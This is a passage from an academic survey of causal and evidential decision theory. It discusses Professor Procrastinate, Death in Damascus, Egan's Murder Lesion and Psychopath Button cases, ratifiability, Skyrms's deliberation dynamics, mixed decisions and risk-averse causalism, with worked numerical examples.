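| Evidential, next act | The same, plus the next act | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Doesn't sign, takes one box |
| Evidential, whole policy | The same, plus all the acts its policy prescribes | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet | Doesn't sign, takes one box |

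The agent that conditions on its whole policy knows, before any kitten appears, that it wouldn't pet one. It takes this as a sign that it is free of the parasite, so it skips the doctor. The agent that conditions only on its next act would draw that conclusion only when it met a kitten, so at the start it still thinks the doctor is worth the fee.

Signing the contract is a present act that causes a later choice. Taking both boxes normally brings an extra $1,000, but with the contract it costs $1,000 overall. The causal agent will therefore take one box, and since the predictor can foresee this, signing is worth the $300,000. The causal agent would not sign after the forecast because it would be too late. The evidential agents don't need the contract because they would take one box anyway.

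All three versions, including the causal one, treat past acts as evidence. A causal agent will therefore treat today's act as evidence tomorrow, even though it ignores that evidence when choosing the act today. Ahmed bases his main sequential objection to CDT on this difference, using it to construct cases in which, he argues, a causal agent is bound to lose.

The result about CDT is also limited because the recommendations depend on which uncertainties the modeller assigns to the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding that. If there is only one possible hidden state, sequential CDT makes the same recommendations as the version of EDT that conditions on the next act.

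More important for Ben, all three versions are sophisticated in a demanding sense, because they assume that the agent will take the best act at every later point. The agent's model includes probabilities for its own acts, but the agent uses them only to make inferences about the hidden state. In the problem with harms of 0, 5 and 7, such an agent would abstain today however bad its record was. The theorem doesn't cover how an agent should plan if it expects to fail.

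### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued about that question since the 1970s, usually with a story about a professor who puts things off. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives a version in which someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that a graduate student will soon present as a job talk. If he agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, the student will find a less helpful reviewer and get a second-rate job. If he agrees and doesn't write it, the student will get no job. The question is whether he should agree, given that he is able to write the review but would freely choose not to if he agreed.

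Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter made it famous in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). They say he should decline, because what would happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he agreed. This view is called actualism. Possibilists, such as Patricia Greenspan, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, say he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts he can perform.

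CDT evaluates a single act as actualists do. Suppose the first-rate job is worth 10, the second-rate job 6 and no job 0, and let w be the professor's probability for writing the review if he agrees. Agreeing has a U of 10w and declining has a U of 6, so being able to write the review is not enough, and he should agree only if w is above 0.6.

The debate in ethics usually assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would do. CDT requires only a probability, so it also applies to agents who think their future choices are genuinely open. *Probabilism* (2023) defends a third position in the ethical debate for people who hold this view.

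Actualism seems inconsistent. It implies that the professor ought to decline, and also that he ought to agree and then write, since that is the best combination he can manage, but he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter discuss this problem in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes. They reply that he could still do everything he ought to do. If he did agree and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write after agreeing, so the reason for declining would disappear.

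They also separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare, as *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains. To find out whether the professor ought to agree, one compares agreeing with declining. To find out whether he ought to agree and write, one compares that combination with the others.

Under the rule about present control, a causal agent should compare only the options it can choose now. If the professor can form an intention today that will reliably get the review written, he can choose now to agree and write, and he should. If his intentions tend to fade, he can only choose whether to agree, and perhaps whether to take a further step that would raise w, such as promising the student a draft by Friday.

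Possibilists object that this lets him use his own laziness as an excuse. The objection has some force as a point about blame, since he is at fault for being someone who wouldn't write the review. But if he agreed to write it, the student would suffer for that fault. One can also fairly ask whether his forecast is honest, since a low w has to come from evidence, such as a drawer full of unwritten reviews, and not from a wish to avoid the work.

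Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* raises a further difficulty for CDT in general, about what "if he agreed" should hold fixed. Suppose you are afraid of heights and have decided to stay away from a cliff edge. If you had gone to the edge, you would presumably not have been afraid, and going there unafraid might well be better than staying away afraid. That doesn't mean you should have gone, because you can't choose to lose your fear. Similarly, the professor shouldn't imagine himself agreeing because he has become diligent, and then count the review a diligent man would write as a result of agreeing. But holding all his motives fixed is also a problem, because it means supposing that he does something he has no good reason to do. Schwarz finds problems with both answers and regards this as a real worry about how to formulate CDT.

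## When does predicting a choice change which choice is best?

When temperament links Ben's choices on the two days, CDT implies that he should smoke today if he expects to smoke and abstain if he expects to abstain. Susan should smoke whatever she expects to do. Ben's problem is an example of what Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call decision dependence, where the act you ought to choose can depend on which act you expect to choose. They mean what you ought to do given your beliefs, whatever the facts are. In this sense, a hungry guest who has no idea that the hors d'oeuvres contain botulism ought to eat them. It is natural for this kind of advice to depend on beliefs about botulism, but odder for it to depend on beliefs about the choice it is supposed to settle.

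### How the prediction enters the comparison

Take a choice between two acts, A and B, and let s be the agent's probability for A. Its probability for a dependency hypothesis K is then:

P(K) = s × P(K | A) + (1 − s) × P(K | B)

Assume that the two conditional probabilities stay fixed while s changes. Philosophers call this way of revising beliefs Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, and Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, traces decision dependence to the combination of Jeffrey conditioning and the formula for U. Putting this P(K) into that formula gives the gap between the two acts:

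U(A) − U(B) = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here a is the amount by which A beats B for an agent certain of doing A, and b is the amount by which A beats B for an agent certain of doing B. As s, the agent's probability of doing A, rises from 0 to 1, the gap moves in a straight line from b to a, so it can change sign at most once. If a and b are both positive, A is better whatever the agent expects. If their signs differ, the gap changes sign at s = b ÷ (b − a). When b is positive and a is negative, A looks better only while s is below that value, and the choice is self-frustrating. When b is negative and a is positive, A looks better only once s is above it, and the choice is self-reinforcing.

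For Susan, a and b are both 10, since expecting to smoke lowers the U of both acts by the same amount. Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who goes from expecting to take both boxes to expecting to take one becomes far more confident that the million is there. This adds $980,000 to the U of each act, so the U of taking both boxes is still $1,000 higher than that of taking one.

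### Self-frustrating choices

The oldest example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) notes that versions of the story go back to the ninth century or earlier. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

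To turn this into a decision problem, suppose the man knows that Death's appointment book names one city, that he will die if and only if he is in that city, and that the entry comes from a reliable prediction made weeks ago. Say the prediction is 90% reliable, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. If s is his probability for going to Aleppo, his probability that the book says Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8s. So:

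U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8s

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8s

Aleppo is better only while s is below 0.5. As soon as he leans towards either city, the other one looks safer.

The turning point can differ from 0.5. In a version from *Tournament Decision Theory*, the traveller starts in Aleppo, where all their friends and family live. Surviving is worth 1,000, being in Aleppo is worth another 100, and Death's prediction is practically certain to be right. If s is now the probability of staying, U is 1,100 − 1,000s for staying and 1,000s for leaving, so staying is better only when s is below 0.55.

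Egan gave two further examples that have dominated the recent debate. In the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She has trained and would probably hit, but a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. Joyce (2012) makes Alfred a despot, so that the country would be better off without him, and sets the value of shooting at −30 with the lesion and 10 without it. Not shooting is worth 0 either way. Suppose that Mary's probability for having the lesion is 0.6 given that she shoots and 0.1 given that she doesn't. If s is her probability of shooting, then:

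P(lesion) = 0.6s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.5s

U(shoot) = −30 × (0.1 + 0.5s) + 10 × (0.9 − 0.5s) = 6 − 20s

Shooting is therefore better exactly when s is below 0.3. It is worth 6 if Mary is sure she won't shoot and −14 if she is sure she will.

The loop arises only if the evidence is strong enough. If shooting raised the probability of the lesion only from 0.1 to 0.2, the U of shooting would fall only from 6 to 2 as s rose. Shooting would still be better at every value of s, so Mary would not need to predict her choice.

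Egan's other example is the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them and is fairly sure that he isn't one. But he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very strongly prefers living among psychopaths to dying. Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* sets the value of pressing at −90 if Paul is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and the value of doing nothing at 0. If exactly the psychopaths would press, Paul's probability of being a psychopath equals s, his probability of pressing. The expected utility (U) of pressing is then 10 − 100s, so pressing is better than doing nothing only when s is below 0.1.

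### Self-reinforcing choices

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a "nice demon" who has predicted which of two acts a player will perform and has arranged a reward for it. The player gets 1 for Act 1 if the demon predicted Act 1, 2 for Act 2 if the demon predicted Act 2, and nothing if the demon was wrong. The player is certain that the demon was right. If s is the probability of Act 1:

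U(Act 1) = s

U(Act 2) = 2 × (1 − s)

Act 1 is better when s is above 2/3. Skyrms's player starts with s at 0.9, so U is 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2. CDT therefore recommends Act 1, and Act 1's U rises as the player becomes more confident of choosing it. If the player had started out 90% sure of choosing Act 2, CDT would have recommended Act 2, and the player would have received twice the reward.

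Skyrms compares the situation to a game in which the player and the demon both want to coordinate. Two friends who can't reach each other may both go to the worse of two restaurants because each expects the other to be there. Neither is making a mistake, given what they expect, but both would be better off if they had started with different expectations. The player's expectation, unlike the friends', is about their own choice, so they might be able to change it by choosing Act 2. A causal decision theorist will reply that this wouldn't help, because the demon has already chosen which act to reward, probably Act 1, in which case switching to Act 2 would earn nothing.

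This seems to me a harder case for CDT than Death in Damascus, although it has received less attention. Self-frustrating choices give the agent a reason to reconsider, but here the agent can settle on the worse of two stable choices without any reason to reconsider.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983. He wanted to stop his evidential theory from recommending one box in Newcomb's problem, and proposed that agents choose acts that would still look best by the probabilities they would have after finally deciding on them. Skyrms gives a precise definition. Act A is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative B:

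Σ_K P(K | A) × u(A, K) ≥ Σ_K P(K | A) × u(B, K)

The left side is V(A). The right side is the causal utility B would have for an agent certain of doing A. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is not ratifiable because someone certain of doing so expects $990,000 from that act and $991,000 from taking both. Taking both boxes is ratifiable because someone certain of doing so expects $11,000 from that act and $10,000 from taking one.

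With two acts, A is ratifiable when a is at least 0, and B is ratifiable when b is at most 0, so a self-frustrating problem has no ratifiable act and a self-reinforcing one has two. The table shows the result for each case, using the numbers above.

| Problem | s is the probability of | That act has the higher U when | Ratifiable acts | Higher V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smoking | Always | Smoking | Abstaining |
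| Newcomb's problem | Taking both boxes | Always | Taking both boxes | Taking one box |
| Death in Damascus | Going to Aleppo | s is below 0.5 | None | Neither |
| Death in Damascus, with friends in Aleppo | Staying in Aleppo | s is below 0.55 | None | Staying |
| Murder Lesion | Shooting | s is below 0.3 | None | Not shooting |
| Psychopath Button | Pressing | s is below 0.1 | None | Not pressing |
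| Nice demon | Act 1 | s is above 2/3 | Both | Act 2 |

The last column does not depend on s. V(A) uses only probabilities conditional on A, and raising s makes A more likely without changing how likely each dependency hypothesis is given A. For Mary, V is −14 for shooting and 0 for not shooting, whether or not she expects to shoot. V would change only if her growing inclination to shoot also changed the conditional probabilities, for instance because a violent urge was a symptom of the lesion.

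Some defenders of EDT have suggested that V and U agree by the time the agent decides. Skyrms uses the nice demon to show that this can't be true in general. Throughout deliberation, V is 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, but once the player has settled on Act 1, U is 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. For V and U to agree, the player would have to raise the probability that the demon was wrong from zero. Anyone known to revise beliefs in that way could be led to accept a series of bets that lost money whatever happened.

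### Egan's argument against CDT

Egan thinks these cases refute CDT. Mary initially doubts that she will shoot. If her probability of shooting is 0.1, her probability for the lesion is only 0.15, and shooting has a U of 4. Under CDT, she should therefore shoot. But if she does, she probably has the lesion and will probably miss. Paul is in the same position with the button. Egan holds that when there are two options, it is irrational to take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, at least with payoffs like these, so a theory on which Mary should shoot or Paul should press must be wrong. He reports that some people don't share his intuition about Mary but that nearly everyone shares it about Paul.

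According to Egan, CDT's trouble with cases like Mary's comes from the same feature that gave it the right answer for Susan. Causal decision theorists aim to recommend the act that the agent expects to have the best results. Their formula does this by holding fixed the agent's initial beliefs about how things depend on what it does, but in cases like Mary's, the agent would no longer hold those beliefs once it decided to act on them.

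Egan gives a starker example in which you have a time machine and want to save a document lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria. You can either smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. You are skilled and well equipped, so while you are undecided you may be confident that you would prevent the fire if you tried. But you know that the fire happened, so any attempt to prevent it will fail. CDT can still recommend trying. Egan says he wishes he had a theory to replace CDT, but he does not have one.

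### Has Mary misapplied the theory?

The usual reply is that Egan applies CDT to out-of-date beliefs. Armendt says that CDT ranks acts by the agent's current beliefs. While Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, she also thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion, and given those beliefs shooting is the better act. If she then notices that she is about to shoot, her probability for the lesion goes up, and CDT recommends not shooting. It never recommends shooting to someone who expects to miss. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues similarly that Egan judges the act on one description of the situation while CDT evaluates it on another, and that the two descriptions are inconsistent. Cantwell still thinks the case reveals a problem, because CDT can recommend acts that look inferior once the agent has decided on them.

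Schwarz adds that the situation Egan describes may be impossible for an agent who knows that it is rational. If pressing the button were rational, and Paul knew he was rational, he would expect to press it and so could not be confident that he wasn't a psychopath. Skyrms proves a more general result. Suppose an agent knows that it will choose an act with the highest U, and knows which act it would choose after learning anything it might learn before choosing, including how it would break a tie. Then it must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is certain from the start that it will take both boxes. In Paul's problem no act is ratifiable, so nobody facing it can know both of these things about themselves.

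Joyce holds that before choosing, an agent should take account of all the relevant information that is freely available, including, in Mary's case, her inclination to shoot. On his view, if she shoots because of her initial beliefs and ignores what that inclination reveals about the lesion, she has misapplied CDT. Armendt regards using such information as sensible advice but not as part of CDT. Deliberation takes time, and if Mary has to act at once, she may reasonably do what looks best so far. Armendt thinks she would be making a mistake if she noticed the new evidence and then chose as if she hadn't.

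Neither version gives Egan the verdict he wanted, which is that Mary should clearly not shoot. Once she is confident that she won't, she has good reason to think that her aim is fine, and shooting looks better again. Armendt suspects that people's intuitions about the case come from taking one step in this reasoning and stopping there. That may well be true of Mary. It is less convincing for the traveller with friends in Aleppo, who will almost certainly meet Death in either city and would much rather do so at home. *Tournament Decision Theory* takes staying to be the only permissible choice, yet CDT favours leaving whenever the traveller's probability of staying is above 0.55. (Revising s until neither act looks better, which is how Joyce thinks deliberation should go, gives a tie at 0.55.)

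Other critics say that Egan's cases make no difference to the argument over CDT. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. In his later book, he also argues that causal decision theorists can't avoid recommending that Paul press the button. Suppose there is a second button that does the same thing for a small fee, but which people press whether or not they are psychopaths. If Paul is confident that he isn't a psychopath, pressing this second button is better than doing nothing. Pressing the original button has the same effect without the fee, so Ahmed concludes that it must also be better than doing nothing.

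Schwarz replies that the value of pressing a button depends on what else Paul could do. With a fee of 1, the second button is worth −91 if he is a psychopath and 9 if he isn't. If he must press one of the two, the original button is better by 1 in either case, so he should expect to press it. He will then be almost sure that he is a psychopath, and pressing it will have a U of about −90. If his only alternative to pressing the original button is to do nothing, and he is 90% sure that he will do nothing, pressing it has a U of 0. Ahmed's chain of comparisons works only if Paul's beliefs about himself stay the same from one choice to the next. Schwarz's answer seems right, but it implies that CDT can't rank two acts until the other available acts are specified.

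### Is decision dependence itself a defect?

One can accept the reply to Egan and still object to a theory in which self-prediction matters this much. In the Aleppo case, suppose the traveller knows they are lazy and will probably stay at home. According to CDT, this is a reason to leave, since Death will probably be in Aleppo. *Tournament Decision Theory* objects that an agent shouldn't base a free choice on its own laziness, because it can create conclusive evidence against its forecast by choosing. Joyce made much the same point in his reply to Levi.

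The objection is weaker against an agent who uses the forecast only as evidence about Death. Laziness that Death could have noticed weeks ago is evidence about where he will be. But a decision to leave would also be evidence about where he will be, and CDT gives the agent no way to take that into account before it has begun to lean towards leaving.

*Tournament Decision Theory* takes from Ahmed a further case that causes trouble for CDT whatever the agent predicts. In the original Death in Damascus, with survival worth 1,000 and a practically perfect prediction, the traveller can pay a fee of 1 to let a coin choose the city, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. Using the coin gives an even chance of survival, so its U is 499. But whatever the traveller believes about where Death is, at least one city has a U of 500 or more, so CDT never recommends the coin. V is 499 for using the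 coin and about 0 for going straight to either city. Most people would surely pay the fee, and requiring the agent to use up-to-date beliefs doesn't help CDT here.

EDT avoids these objections but recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. CDT isn't the only theory with decision dependence. *Tournament Decision Theory* finds it in a wide range of views in ethics and practical rationality, wherever something relevant to evaluating an act can depend on the decision itself. Actualism about Professor Procrastinate looks like an example, since his reason for declining depends on what he would later choose.

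## How does deliberation reach an equilibrium?

If Mary in the Murder Lesion problem became certain that she would do whichever act looked best, she would never settle, because shooting looks better only while her probability of doing it is below 0.3. Skyrms described a more gradual process in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. The agent only leans towards the acts that look best, considers the evidence this gives her, and compares the acts again.

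### The Nash map

In the model that Pacuit (2012) summarises in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, the agent starts with a probability for each act and calculates each act's U. It then raises its probabilities for acts whose U is above the status quo, which is the average U of all its acts, weighted by their current probabilities. The new probabilities are evidence about the dependency hypotheses, so the agent updates its probabilities for those too, recalculates U and repeats. Deliberation has reached an equilibrium when another round would change nothing.

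The agent becomes more inclined toward a higher-ranked option instead of choosing it immediately because it knows that further thought may change the ranking. As long as another round of deliberation might change its decision and has no downside, the agent has no reason to act on the current ranking.

Skyrms's main rule for the size of each step is the Nash map. Let c(A) be the amount by which U(A) exceeds the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. Then:

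p'(A) = (k × p(A) + c(A)) ÷ (k + Σ c)

Here p(A) is the agent's present probability for A, p'(A) is its new one, and Σ c is the sum of c over all the acts. The positive number k is an "index of caution", and the higher it is, the more slowly the agent changes its probabilities.

Suppose Mary starts out certain that she won't shoot, so s = 0, and that k is 10. Not shooting is always worth 0.

| Round | s | U(shoot) | Status quo | c(shoot) | c(not shoot) | New s |
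|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | −1.50 | −0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.355 | −1.10 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 0.342 | −0.83 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.332 |

In the first round, her new probability of shooting is (0 + 6) ÷ (10 + 6) = 0.375. This is above 0.3, so not shooting now looks better, and she moves back toward 0.3 in smaller and smaller steps. At 0.3, her probability for the lesion would be 0.25, both acts would have a U of 0, and she would have no reason to prefer either. She never quite reaches 0.3, so computer versions of the model stop once the remaining gains are small enough.

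An agent who adjusts with too little caution may never reach an equilibrium. With k = 1, Mary's first step takes her to 0.857 and her second to 0.081, and she eventually swings between about 0.81 and 0.09 forever. The notes to an online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), advise users to raise k if they don't reach an equilibrium. Armendt points out that an agent in Death in Damascus who adjusts continuously is certain to converge, and that one who moves in separate steps will converge if the steps shrink suitably over time.

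The Nash map is one of many rules that, in Skyrms's phrase, "seek the good". Such a rule raises an act's probability only if the act is better than the status quo, and if any acts are better, it raises their total probability. All these rules have the same equilibria, which are the states in which no act is better than the status quo. In such a state, every act that the agent thinks it might perform has the same U, and no other act has a higher U.

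### Rules that can't raise a zero

The Nash map raised Mary's probability of shooting from zero, which ordinary Bayesian learning never does. A Bayesian multiplies each probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

Skyrms wanted to treat deliberation as Bayesian learning, with the results of each calculation as the evidence. But Bayes's rule needs the probability of getting those results given each act, and his deliberators don't have those probabilities. He therefore also considers rules that multiply an act's probability by a larger factor the higher its U is. For Mary, the factor can be U plus 20, which is never negative. If she starts at s = 0, she stays there, even though shooting looks better by 6. If she starts at s = 0.01, s rises to 0.013 after one round and about 0.095 after ten, and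 eventually approaches 0.3.

Skyrms remarks that someone who is absolutely sure what they will do has no need to deliberate, and that they should leave out of their deliberation any act they are sure they won't perform. This might justify a rule that leaves Mary at zero probability of shooting. But Mary can still shoot, and by her own calculation she would do better to. The Nash map handles this case better, but it treats all acts below the status quo alike, however bad some of them are.

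Mary ends up in the same place from any starting point except certainty, provided that her steps are small enough. In a self-reinforcing problem, where a player ends up depends on where they start. The nice demon's player does better with Act 1 when s, the probability of Act 1, is above 2/3. With k = 10, the Nash map moves a player at 0.7 to 0.701, and eventually towards certainty of Act 1. It moves a player at 0.6 to 0.593, and eventually towards certainty of Act 2. A player at exactly 2/3 would stay there, but even a slight change in s would send them towards one of the two certainties.

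### What does it mean to end at 0.3?

Deliberation may leave Mary 30% confident that she will shoot Alfred, but she will either shoot him or not. Philosophers disagree about how these final probabilities relate to what she does.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes the equilibrium probabilities to be a "mixed decision", a term from game theory for a decision to perform certain acts with certain probabilities. On his tentative view, making a mixed decision is just having certain probabilities for one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. He doesn't think Mary should roll a die, because people rarely have a chance device that could act for them, and if Mary had one, she would face a different problem, with a separate option for every way of setting the device. On this view, decision theory evaluates the final probabilities and not the acts themselves. Arntzenius admits that this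 is odd, but he accepts it because it allows agents to follow a maxim he takes from Édith Piaf, that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. If Mary decides outright on either act, she will wish she had chosen the other, but at 0.3 she has nothing to regret.

In his 2012 paper on regret and instability, Joyce reaches the same probabilities from a claim about belief. Suppose Mary gives shooting a probability of 0.1. Shooting then has the higher U, so she is only 10% confident that she will do what she currently thinks best. A rational agent who knows that she maximises U can't believe that, and the conflict goes away only at 0.3. Joyce requires her to take her own leanings fully into account, and once she has, the two acts are tied and she may pick either. She doesn't have to shoot three times in ten, because the 0.3 is only her confidence that she will shoot.

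Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, prefers to treat indecision as a real state of mind, of the same kind as a decision. Both cause acts, but which act indecision causes is a matter of chance, at least from the agent's point of view. If Mary is 30% inclined to shoot, she has a 30% chance of shooting. Schwarz wants decision theory to connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, so that it could serve as instructions for building an ideal agent. A theory that specified only what Mary should expect of herself would not do that.

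### The comparison with Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Every finite game has one if mixed strategies are allowed, and Arntzenius uses the same kind of proof to show that every finite decision problem has a deliberational equilibrium. If small changes in the agent's probabilities lead to only small changes in the revised ones, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that revision leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged.

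In a game, each player can treat the other players' acts as states of the world, compute U, lean towards the better acts, and then work out how the others will have revised their probabilities. Suppose the players begin with the same probabilities for everyone's acts, regard those acts as independent of each other, and know one another's rules for revising. Suppose also that these rules seek the good. Skyrms proved that their deliberations are then in equilibrium exactly when their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. Since the players regard their acts as independent, U and V are equal, and it makes no difference whether they follow CDT or EDT.

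Pacuit works through the first step of an example. Ann chooses Up or Down and Bob chooses Left or Right. Up and Left gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, Down and Right gives Ann 1 and Bob 2, and the other combinations give both nothing. They both start with a probability of 0.2 for Up and 0.4 for Left. Up is then worth 0.8 to Ann and Down 0.6, so with k = 10 the probability of Up rises to 0.213. Right is worth 1.6 to Bob and Left 0.2, so the probability of Left falls to 0.379. If they continue, the probability of Left drops below 1/3 in the fourth round. Down is then worth more to Ann than Up, so the probability of Up starts to fall, and they end up at Down and Right, the outcome Bob prefers.

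Arntzenius concedes that these are strong assumptions. The independence assumption also fails in the cases that led him to mixed decisions. Ann thinks Bob's choice is independent of the act she ends up performing, but Mary thinks she is more likely to have the lesion if she ends up shooting.

### Is the equilibrium really stable?

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this difference undermines Arntzenius's solution. In Mary's case, both acts have a U of 0 at s = 0.3, so the status quo, as their weighted average, also has a U of 0. But she gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to shooting with the lesion, which is worth −30, and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to shooting without it, which is worth 10. Otherwise she doesn't shoot and gets 0. Her expected payoff is therefore −5.4 + 1.2 = −4.2. If she can keep or abandon her mixed decision, she should abandon it, because either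 act, chosen outright, has a U of 0.

The average was wrong because it gave her the same 25% chance of having the lesion whichever act she performed. Plommer compares this to a bet about two pets, Tom and Tim, who are brothers, so both are cats or both are dogs, with equal probability. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose, even though either bet is fair on its own.

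In Plommer's main example, a game show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresaw the contestant would leave shut, and the contestant gets an extra $10 for opening box A. At equilibrium the contestant assigns a probability of 11/20 to opening A, and opening either box has a U of 55. If the host could foresee only the contestant's probabilities, and had randomly put the money in B with probability 11/20 and in A with probability 9/20, the mixed decision would also be worth $55. But if he foresaw which box the contestant would actually open, the contestant has no chance of the $100, and the mixed decision is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50.

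Plommer proves that if neither act is ratifiable in a problem with two acts and two states, no mixed decision is ratifiable either, provided that the probabilities of the states given each act stay fixed. To an agent who is sure of making a mixed decision, that decision is worth the average of the two acts' V. At least one of the acts, and normally both, will then have a higher U than the mixed decision.

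A defender of mixed decisions might say that medical cases are different. Mary's leaning towards shooting may be a symptom of the lesion, but once she has settled on a 0.3 probability of shooting, pure chance could determine whether she shoots, and her choice would give her no further evidence about the lesion. Plommer answers that this changes the case. Mary's original probabilities imply that, at equilibrium, she has a 72% chance of shooting if she has the lesion and a 16% chance if she doesn't. If pure chance determined whether she shoots, both figures would be 30%.

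A better reply is that the mixture is a state of belief, as Arntzenius holds, rather than an option Mary chooses. If so, it doesn't matter that either act would be better. But this weakens the argument from regret that led him to mixed decisions. Mary must eventually act, and once she finds herself shooting, she will think she probably has the lesion and wish she had held back. Plommer raises this objection too and thinks Arntzenius has no adequate answer to it.

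Plommer tentatively sides with Joyce. Joyce's argument doesn't require mixed decisions to have any particular value, so Mary should still be 30% confident that she will shoot, and she may still choose either act. Joyce also allowed her to choose a mixture of the two, and Plommer's only correction is that she shouldn't. Since no decision is ratifiable, rationality can't require her to make a ratifiable one. But it is unclear how she ever acts, because as soon as she picks shooting and expects to go through with it, not shooting looks better again. If tied acts are permissible, she may have to stop deliberating at some point and do one of them.

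### Does a causal agent have to reach equilibrium?

Armendt thinks Arntzenius and Joyce both add something to CDT that it doesn't need. CDT ranks acts by the agent's current beliefs, so he sees no requirement to reach equilibrium before acting. He cites Skyrms's remark that an agent who runs out of time before reaching equilibrium is no more likely to have made a worse response than a better one, absent special information to the contrary.

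Deliberating usually keeps the agent from doing something else, and finding the equilibrium can be hard when payoffs are uneven. Armendt therefore recommends that agents just pick an option once they notice they are going back and forth and can see that more thought would end in a tie. He thinks everyone in the debate can accept this shortcut, but admits that in problems with many options, agents may first have to rule out those that aren't part of the tie.

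Joyce and Armendt also don't think that foreseeable regret makes a choice irrational. Whichever act Mary performs, she will have some reason to wish she had done the other, so regret gives her no basis for choosing between them. That seems right when both acts would bring regret. Arntzenius's maxim, that a rational agent should not be able to foresee regretting her choice, is more plausible when one option would bring none.

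Another objection to requiring stable advice is that it conflicts with Savage's sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that something is true or learned that it is false, you should prefer that act now. Standard CDT satisfies the principle because it averages over dependency hypotheses with the same weights for every act. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible decision theory with stable advice satisfies it.

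### Why not simply refrain?

Egan and many others think Mary should not shoot Alfred, but none of these accounts gives that answer. Joyce and Armendt permit her to shoot, and Arntzenius wants her to be 30% confident that she will. Armendt attributes the common view to stopping after one step of reasoning, and Joyce suggests that framing and loss aversion may also contribute. Armendt is less sure of this, since Egan's argument is about what Mary confidently expects, not how much she fears missing.

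Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, develops an explanation based on risk. The ordinary formula for U is neutral about risk: a gain of 10 with probability 0.5 counts the same as a certain gain of 5. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. With two outcomes, an act's value is:

worst outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

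Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function representing the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse.

Solomon applies this to Paul and the Psychopath Button, with different numbers from those used earlier. Pressing is worth −1,000 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he isn't, and his probability of being one is 0.9 if he presses and 0.05 if he doesn't. When he is 95% confident that he isn't a psychopath, pressing has an ordinary U of 45. With r(p) = p², it is worth −1,000 + 0.9025 × 1,100 = −7.25, so he should do nothing. A risk-neutral Paul reaches equilibrium at about a 5% probability of pressing, while a risk-averse Paul can be certain that he won't press and have no reason to reconsider.

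Mary's case shows that this depends on the numbers. With r(p) = p², shooting is still worth −30 + 0.81 × 40 = 2.4 when she is sure she won't shoot, so refraining isn't stable, although her equilibrium falls from 0.3 to about 0.07. With r(p) = p³, shooting would be worth −0.84 when she is sure she won't shoot, so she could settle on not shooting.

Solomon's main target is a newer problem, Spencer and Wells's Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. If a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, the other box holds $100. If it predicted the envelope, each box holds $50. Spencer and Wells think that the agent should take the envelope. Whatever the prediction was, the two boxes hold $100 in total, so their average U is 50 and at least one box always has a higher U than the envelope. A risk-neutral causal agent who deliberates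 in Skyrms's way therefore ends up certain that it won't take the envelope. If the agent is risk-averse, with r(p) = p², and the predictor is 90% accurate, there is an equilibrium in which all three options are tied and the agent is about 85% confident that it will take the envelope.

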